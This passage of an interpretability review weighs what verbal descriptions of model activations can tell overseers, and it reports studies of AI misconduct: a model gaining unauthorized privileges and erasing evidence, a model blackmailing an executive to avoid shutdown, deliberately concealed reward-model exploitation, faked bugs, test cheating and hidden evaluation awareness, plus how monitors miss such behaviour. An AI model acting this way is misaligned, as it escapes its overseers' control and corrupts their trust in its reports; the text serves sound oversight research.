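The part of the activation that the reconstructor recovers could also include inexpressible content, even if the FVE were perfect. If a state that nobody can describe always accompanies legal prose, the reconstructor can rebuild that state from the word "contract", and it will count towards the FVE as if the text had conveyed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern, that some information may be "unverbalizable" for the model. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to report the trigger even when other methods can detect it. But once researchers have found the trigger, they can often write it down, so this would limit what the model can say about itself rather than what people can say about it.

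Researchers could instead apply the test proposed earlier for noisy features to the remainder $\mathbf{h} - R(z)$. The remainder would be a candidate for inexpressible content only if it stopped shrinking with longer descriptions and more training, and if removing it from the activations changed the model's behaviour.

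## Describing features with examples, equations and new words

Besides giving a feature a short label, researchers can show examples of what it represents, write an equation or coin a new word. Some methods measure a feature's content without describing it. Equations have worked best where researchers already knew which quantity varied, as when they used a helix to describe how models represent numbers. The reader has to know what each term in the equation stands for. Researchers test the equation by replacing the model's real activation with the value the equation gives. For most features, nobody has identified a quantity to build an equation from, and examples are easier to find.

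### Learning from examples

In an example-based test, a person sees some inputs that activate a feature and has to say which other inputs also activate it. Such tests are older than SAEs. In 2009, Chang and colleagues asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a group produced by a topic model, a program that sorts words into topics. Borowski and colleagues (2020) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of images and asked which one strongly activated a given part of an image model.

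In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) review these studies and adapt the idea to text. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell where it is active, even if nobody can state its meaning in a sentence. Each trial shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder.

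On 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder in 65% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. If they either recognized the intruder or guessed, the share $p$ of trials in which they recognized it satisfies

$$p + \frac{1-p}{5} = 0.65$$

which gives $p \approx 0.56$. With the most strongly activating passages, accuracy rose to 78%. For about one feature in seven it was below 30%. The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who are probably better at this than most overseers. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.85, so a language model could plausibly run the test on features in bulk.

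Examples can also convey degree. In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. When four came from the top tenth of the feature's range and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one in 51% of trials. A detection score would not distinguish between these five passages. But when four came from the bottom tenth and one from the top, Llama found the odd one in only about 13% of trials, which is worse than guessing, so the variant isn't yet a reliable measure of degree.

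Someone who has studied the four passages can think of the feature as "that pattern", much as McDowell's perceiver thinks of a colour as "that shade". Predicting new cases is harder than re-identifying a shade, because the learner has to extend the pattern to a new passage. But the intruder test is easier in another way, because the examples stay in view, like two paint chips side by side. An overseer would need to recognize the pattern in a transcript days later. Researchers could test for that by removing the examples and asking about single passages after a delay.

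Examples can also fit more than one rule. Four passages about coffee fit "coffee", "hot drinks" and "words beginning with *coff*", and a person who guessed any of these would reject an intruder about tax law. The procedure doesn't require intruders to closely resemble the examples, so a wrong guess can go undetected, as it can in detection scoring.

A good result also doesn't show that the content is hard to put into words. Researchers could test this by giving one group examples and another group the best available label, then having both predict the same difficult cases. If the group with examples kept predicting better as the labels improved, the feature would belong on the third level of the scale of describability, where only examples or equations suffice.

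Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper score, which is embedding scoring with example passages in place of the label. It rises if a new active passage $\mathbf{q}$ is closer to known active passages $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ than to inactive ones $\mathbf{e}_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i^-)\right)$$

A matching calculation covers new passages on which the feature is inactive. The result had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy, probably because the vectors reflect the whole passage more than the particular tokens on which the feature is active.

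Leaving out the explainer removes one source of error, but the result may not be a better measure. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which examined SAEs for image models, found that standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with a caption-based score. In a user study, the caption-based score was the one that matched people's judgments of how good the explanations were.

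### New words for people and models

Examples are awkward to use in conversation or in an instruction. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word encourages people to mistake a machine's concept for their own. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word such as "sentiment$_M$" would remind readers that the machine's category probably differs from theirs.

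One objection is that existing words are enough, if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Their case for new words therefore depends on convenience and precision, and doesn't require any content to be inexpressible. A successful new word would move content from the second level of the scale to the first, but only once somebody has learned it. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

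To teach a word to a model, researchers add a token to its vocabulary and freeze everything else. They put the token into requests such as "Give me a ~short answer" and pair each request $x$ with a response $y_c$ that has the intended quality and a response $y_r$ that lacks it. Training then adjusts only the token's embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers with which the model first encodes it:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

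The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to prefer $y_c$. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Most of these words convey a human idea to the model. To convey a model's idea to humans instead, Hewitt and colleagues had the model Gemma rate its own responses and trained a new word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma rated its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely" plus the new word, and 3.2 when it asked for the reverse. Refusals were often among the lowest-rated responses. A person can learn something about Gemma's standards this way, but only by reading how Gemma uses the word, which is again learning from examples.

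Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model can explain such a word. They taught Gemma 3 4B seven words for simple qualities, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, then asked it what each word meant. A larger model condensed its answers to twelve questions into one description. The team put that description, or a synonym that Gemma had suggested, in place of the word and measured how far the responses moved from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

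$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

| Wording of the request | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| The trained word | 92% |
| The long description | 83% |
| Gemma's first synonym | 25% |
| The best of Gemma's synonyms | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of description conveyed nearly as much as the new word, while a one-word label conveyed far less. The description clearly failed in one case, closing only 32% of the gap for a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

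These figures measure what a text conveys to a model, which may differ from what it conveys to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash the median fell from 37 to 4. "Lack" passes the test as a label, but hardly any human reader would take it to mean brevity. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms.

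All seven qualities already had ordinary names. The team's hardest case was a new word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. People can easily understand that definition, but they still couldn't pick out such a response by reading. Gemma produced suitable responses 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The training taught Gemma something that the examples did not, but it didn't make people better at recognizing the quality.

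A new word adds little if a plain instruction is available. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and ordinary instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the figures were 69.2% and 85.7%. When a request contained both words, the figure for suitability to children fell to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues combined words more successfully after training several together. Mistral could also explain its new vocabulary poorly. When Park and colleagues asked what the children's word meant, some of its answers contained made-up words such as "poornessily".

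A model can also follow instructions that use a new word without reliably recognizing the quality the word stands for. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use new tokens to keep harmful behaviour out of users' reach. In a pilot with two small Qwen models, they tested whether a model could recognize the quality that a word stood for, and whether it gave consistent answers about which of two responses had more of it. Words trained only through requests such as "Give me a ~short answer" failed in 11 of 12 set-ups. When the training included questions about naming, recognizing and comparing the quality, the words passed for every model and concept, although one repeat run fell just short. A researcher could easily have the same problem, using a word to increase a behaviour but not noticing that behaviour in a transcript.

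### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

An overseer might need to learn a concept that no person has yet. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in a program that learned chess by playing against itself, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero compares many sequences of moves before choosing one. The team took the sequence it chose and a worse one it had considered, and searched for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that favoured the chosen sequence at every step $t$:

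$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \geq \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations for the two sequences, and minimizing $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ keeps the direction simple. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the team reversed the inequality. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

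The method had done well on concepts that people already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that directions for the presence of particular pieces met the constraints in about 99% of new cases, and directions for concepts used by the chess engine Stockfish met them in about 76%.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right move in positions that exemplified the concept, improved after training on such positions. This step removed 97.6%. The second kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could, and removed 27.1% of the rest. The share that survived was

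$$0.024 \times 0.729 \approx 1.7\%$$

Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
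| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder check is borderline. If the teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least eight gains in ten changes would happen with probability

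$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 5.5\%$$

The new puzzles may have been easier than the first set. The players may also have learned only to look for surprising moves, and no comparison group practised on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to support much more. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn some machine concepts from examples alone. It doesn't show whether less exceptional players would learn anything, or what share of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, since the filters had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

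The players improved without producing a statement of what they had learned. In one puzzle, the natural move puts a bishop on a central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, so that Black advances a pawn to drive it back, and then retreats it to the central square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

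Each plan is easy to explain, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of pieces, but this description also fits a great deal of other good chess. They accept that it may be incomplete and that the common element isn't immediately clear. If the player learned a single idea, this would be an unusually good example of content that a person can use but nobody can state. However, two extra puzzles are weak evidence that the player did, and there may be no single rule to find because the direction may combine several ideas.

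### Probes and interventions

Other methods measure what a model represents without teaching anyone to recognize it. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. The researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled cases, so a probe can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that accurate predictions on new inputs show that the information is present but not that the model depends on it.

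*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a model's SAE features in two ways: by how heavily a probe relied on them, and by how strongly they influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Ablating features that ranked high on both changed the model's answers far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Ablating the probe-only features disrupted the probe's reading without changing the model's behaviour.

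An encoding probe works in the opposite direction. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of properties people understand and uses regression to rebuild the activations from them. The score is the share of variance the properties fail to recover, or 1 minus the FVE. If leaving out a property raises this score, the property contributes something the others don't.

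The two kinds of probe can rank the same properties differently. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. Yet speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to the encoding probe's reconstruction. Encoding probes also separate properties that tend to occur together. In the text model BERT, grammatical properties improved the reconstruction even when the probe already had information about the words.

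In principle, an encoding probe could measure how much of an activation remains unexplained after researchers include every property they can name. As with the helix and NLAs, a large remainder wouldn't prove that the rest is inexpressible. Here, the linear regression might just fit poorly. Shen and colleagues also stress that the method is observational, so it doesn't show which properties the model uses.

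Steering and ablation do show that, and they need no prior theory of what a feature represents. A person studies what changes when researchers turn the feature up or down, and succeeds if they can predict the effect in a new context. The evidence covers only the contexts and strengths that researchers have tried. Somebody also has to say what changed in the output, so the method still relies on words or a chosen measurement.

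### Whether one model can interpret another

On an optimistic view, models converge on the same representations as they improve, so one model could interpret another and explain it to us. People then wouldn't need to learn machine concepts themselves. Hewitt and colleagues, in their case for new words, discuss a version in which the gap between human and machine concepts also closes with scale. They grant that the gap may have narrowed while models were approaching human ability, but expect it to widen again as models surpass people. They also doubt that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples, in which a meaningless change to the input drastically alters the output.

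Chess offers some support for convergence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it had never seen a human game. But probes for human concepts can find only the concepts that humans and AlphaZero share. Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations on equal numbers of positions from its own games and from human games. In one late layer, the activations from its own games spanned more dimensions (8,269 against 7,857). They take this as a sign that AlphaZero has concepts that don't appear in human play.

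The evidence that one model's representations carry over to another is mixed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA's verbalizer, without retraining, to three copies of its original model, each trained to conceal a different word. The verbalizer gave different answers for the three copies on identical text, so its answers must have depended on the activations. However, the copies were closely related to the original model.

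A probe trained on one model may work poorly on an unrelated one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes probes trained to identify the important steps in a model's reasoning from its activations. A probe trained on GPT-OSS was right 78.3% of the time on that model. Probes trained on four other models were right only 54–62% of the time on GPT-OSS, even after a conversion designed to align the models' activations. The models all seem to represent which steps matter, but in different ways.

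Stronger convergence would help models interpret one another, but people could still misunderstand the models' words. Gemma and Gemini both treated "lack" as a request for brevity. Both come from Google, so similar training may explain the match, but it shows that two models can share a meaning that human readers don't. Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own computations, advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. That check has to include human readers, because a scorer that shares the explainer's vocabulary could give "lack" a high score even if the word led an overseer to look for the wrong thing.

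## What an overseer may infer from a verbal description

A description that is wrong half the time can still show an overseer where to look, but it would be a poor reason to release a model. The table lists five uses of a description, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | What has to be true of the description | Corroboration it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | It is right often enough to be worth following up | A test that could refute the hypothesis, such as an edited prompt or a search of the training data |
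| Supporting a positive finding | It is true of this state in this episode | Intervention on the state, and varied inputs that separate the claim from its rivals |
| Choosing what to steer | It is true of what the state does to the output | Measured effects of steering, compared with random directions and on unrelated tasks |
| Running a monitor | It stays true on new inputs, with known error rates | Labelled cases of good and bad conduct, and a probe to compare it with |
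| Inferring safety from silence | It would have mentioned the danger if there were any | A measured catch rate for that kind of danger, and methods that don't rely on words |

### Suggesting a hypothesis

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA, which turns an activation into a few sentences. In one transcript that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's first apparent cue, the word "vodka". Claude still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the search confirmed that the examples exist, that finding would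 hold even if most of the other sentences in the descriptions were false.

The same team tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score responses during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's announcement of NLAs, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

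SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that the agents could use to connect the biases to reward models. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on general text that didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had some knowledge of their contents. Earlier research found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own data.

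The NLA's advantage also depended on the set-up. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. Even in the favourable case, at least 85% of the audits failed. That failure rate is acceptable for suggesting hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis takes only time to check.

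Auditors may not need an NLA to come up with such ideas. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the Russian answers. They report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. But the result suggests that auditors should ask a language model for hypotheses first, since that is much cheaper than training an NLA.

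### Supporting a positive finding

Developers already report what such tools indicate about particular episodes. Bazzani and Mossing recount that researchers applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 while it was still in training. The descriptions revealed episodes in which it seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it hadn't been given and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. According to a consultancy's summary of that card (Digital Applied, 2026), hidden awareness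 of being graded was present in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the temptation to game the grader was high.

These claims need more evidence than a hypothesis does, because readers may act on them. A word like "hiding" can be active for an innocent reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues read its activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, and found "hiding" before the wrong result came back. They trace the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a similar case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of 491. The NLA mentioned deception only at the point where Claude wrote the answer. The team concluded that Claude had noticed the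 discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of Claude's features supported this conclusion, indicating that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

Verbal descriptions give especially weak support to claims about why a model did something. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. NLAs, activation oracles and labelled SAE features did not improve its predictions or those of models from two other companies.

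The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's description explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do well on models with planted quirks. A planted motive appears as a word unrelated to the conversation, such as "reward" in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so a mention of it doesn't stand out. An overseer who reads that a model was thinking about its grader therefore has to test whether that thought affected what the model did.

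### Whether a model suspects a test

Awareness of being evaluated is the best-studied positive finding. A model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test could behave worse in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations, ran an NLA on 50 random tokens of each response, and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

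The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with real coding sessions at Anthropic, where the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an executive, it detected less awareness than Claude expressed. Descriptions of tokens right beside an explicit statement that this was a test often didn't mention a test. The team therefore uses the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly Claude suspects a test.

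Nobody can observe Claude's suspicion directly, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that it needn't be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. One of the descriptions counted as showing awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which fits their alternative well.

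Varied inputs could separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model real work in the format of a benchmark, then a test that looks exactly like real work but that the model has other reasons to suspect is a test. If the measure tracked the format in both cases, "aware of being evaluated" would be the wrong description.

Intervention provides stronger evidence. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's J-space contained words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" before it had written anything. It also contained "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the directions for 28 tokens like these last two and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which Claude said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail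 attempts rose from 0 to 13.

Ablation might have made Claude behave worse by disrupting its reasoning in general. An earlier experiment on the same model, reported in Anthropic's system card and described in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), makes this less likely. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 tempting scenarios. When researchers steered it away from directions for recognizing a fictional scenario, the rate mostly stayed between 0 and 5% but reached 8–9% with some directions. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

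An overseer can reasonably conclude that the perfect score depended partly on Claude recognizing the test. But in 167 of the 180 runs with ablation, Claude still didn't attempt blackmail, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so it would be wrong to conclude that its good behaviour was only an act. Anthropic also suggests that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

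### Choosing what to steer

Someone who uses a label to decide which feature to turn up or down needs the label to describe the feature's effects correctly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and a measurement of the Hubble constant. An explainer given these passages might well have written "technical exposition". But the Jacobian lens connects the feature's direction with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature is also active on hoax science papers and on the blackmail scenario. When the team suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, Claude identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. A developer who suppressed "technical exposition" to get plainer prose might have made the model less suspicious without realizing it.

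Words chosen with the lens can also account for only part of an effect. In another experiment, the team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to. The model became more honest even when nobody interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 ethics-related word directions raised the score to 0.22, reversing most of the improvement. On a second test, which measured compliance with hidden instructions to deceive users, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it only to 0.23, reversing about half of the improvement. The rest must come from something the chosen words didn't cover.

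Steering can be very precise when researchers know what they are looking for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three hidden objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert. The researchers trained an SAE on the part of each activation that features from a panel of reference models couldn't reconstruct. Suppressing the features they found cut the rate at which the models pursued the planted objectives from 100% to zero, and had no effect on matched controls. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt didn't work, even at four times the strength. An overseer with a correct label would therefore have known what to suppress, but would have had to find out by experiment when to suppress it.

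### Running a monitor

A monitor has to read many episodes that nobody has a particular reason to suspect, so its false alarms matter as much as its catches. Suppose that 1% of episodes contain serious misconduct, that the descriptions reveal it in 60% of those, and that they wrongly suggest it in 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented. In 10,000 episodes there would be 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 60, and 9,900 good ones, of which it flags 495. The probability that an alarm is correct is

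$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0060}{0.0555} \approx 11\%$$

Misconduct is about eleven times as likely after an alarm as before it, which is a good reason to have someone read the transcript. But eight in nine alarms are false, so it would be unfair to treat an alarm as a finding of misconduct.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor reads many tokens and raises an alarm if any one of them looks suspicious, as the measure of evaluation awareness does. If each description had an independent chance of one in a thousand of wrongly suggesting misconduct, 50 of them would do so at least once in

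$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of episodes.

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders are expensive to produce, so users have little choice but to describe only some of the tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that this could miss the ones that matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked better than describing single tokens when Qwen3-8B was making up a result, because signs of the fabrication were present throughout the passage. It worked worse when the model was concealing a secret word, because the word was mostly detectable at the start of the reply and the averaging diluted it. A developer who chose the stretch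 to suit one kind of misconduct could make the monitor worse at detecting another.

The Jacobian lens takes little enough compute to run everywhere. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used it to build a simple score for evaluation awareness from the words "fictional" and "simulation", and compared the score with an NLA, which had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions in Claude's transcripts. A randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that either method is accurate, because both might respond to text that merely looks artificial.

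To measure a monitor's error rates, developers need episodes in which they already know whether the model misbehaved. They can also train a probe on the same episodes. If the probe catches misconduct that the descriptions miss, the information was in the activations and the descriptions left it out. But probes can miss misconduct too. Henry cites research by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's catch rate fell to zero, though the attackers had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

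### Inferring safety from silence

In the same invented example, the monitor stays silent on 9,445 of the 10,000 episodes, and 40 of those are bad. The probability of misconduct after silence is therefore

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.40}{0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0040}{0.9445} \approx 0.42\%$$

This is less than half of the original 1%, so silence is informative. If the catch rate were 20%, silence would lower the probability only to 0.84%. If it were 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, silence would leave the probability at 1%.

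Content that words miss lowers the catch rate by an unknown amount. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches planted misconduct, but planted motives tend to show up as out-of-place words, so the measured rate is probably too high for misconduct that arises naturally. Even so, the audit of the misaligned Haiku had a discouraging result. If 1% of models had a hidden objective, and an audit detected it 15% of the time with no false positives, a clean result would lower the probability that a model had one only from 1% to about 0.85%.

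Adding a second method helps only if it doesn't miss the same things. Suppose the overseer adds another monitor with the same error rates. If the two make their mistakes independently, silence from both lowers the probability of misconduct to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.40^2}{0.01 \times 0.40^2 + 0.99 \times 0.95^2} \approx 0.18\%$$

If they make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 0.42%. An NLA and a list of words from the lens could easily both miss content that is hard to put into words. Neel Nanda, whom Henry quotes, argues that interpretability adds value as one layer of defence if it has some signal and is "de-correlated" from the others. By that reasoning, an overseer whose verbal monitor flags nothing would learn more from edited prompts, a probe or a search of the training data than from a second set of descriptions.

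The absence of a verbal description has already misled an auditor. An AI investigator used the Jacobian lens to examine the transcript in which Claude answered in Russian. It found no words for Russian before "vodka" and concluded that there was no specifically Russian representation at those tokens. The NLA had described one there. The NLA could have been wrong, but the experiment with "champagne" and the faulty training data suggest that the representation was present and the lens missed it.

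Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will clear the model if no description is alarming. They also point out that descriptions are easiest to corroborate for ordinary behaviour and hardest for strategic deception, where nobody knows the true answer. They want the standard of evidence to rise with the harm a mistake could do. Before the absence of alarming descriptions counts in favour of releasing a model, its developer should at least have to state how often the method catches misconduct, how that rate was measured, and on what kinds of misconduct.

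### Misconduct that a model has practised

Claude can do automatic tasks such as line breaking without the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space after enough practice, so a monitor could miss it. They decline to say that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. For instance, a model often rewarded in training for altering test results might come to do so without representing "fake" or "cheat" in any form it could report.

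A natural reply is that the most dangerous behaviour can't be mere habit. A model that wanted to escape control would have to deal with unfamiliar security measures, combine facts it had never seen together and revise its plan when something went wrong. Claude largely lost this kind of flexible reasoning when the team ablated its J-space. The blackmail scenario fits the reply, because the words for leverage and threat appeared as Claude read the emails. The reply also fits an episode in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception.

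There is also some evidence that practice at cheating doesn't automatically hide the signs of it. The team examined several versions of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. After the model had read documents about cheating, its J-space already contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made these words stronger, and the model cheated often during it. Later safety training weakened them, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers read the J-space on ordinary coding requests, not on the agent tasks, so they can't tell whether the remaining misbehaviour left fewer signs.

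The reply is plausible for an elaborate new plan, but a plan can be new as a whole and still consist mostly of practised steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space, but the first addition seems to have taken place outside it. An overseer might similarly see that a model had arrived at "delete the logs" without seeing what led it there. The plan's key idea may also have no single-token name, and the lens could then show it only in fragments. The team also cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space.

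Harm doesn't always require a plan. A coding agent that habitually reports failed tests as passed could do a lot of damage across a million sessions. Finding no sign of this kind of misconduct in the J-space should count as very weak evidence that it isn't happening. It is also the easiest kind to catch without looking inside the model, because it recurs and developers can rerun the tests and compare the results with the agent's reports.
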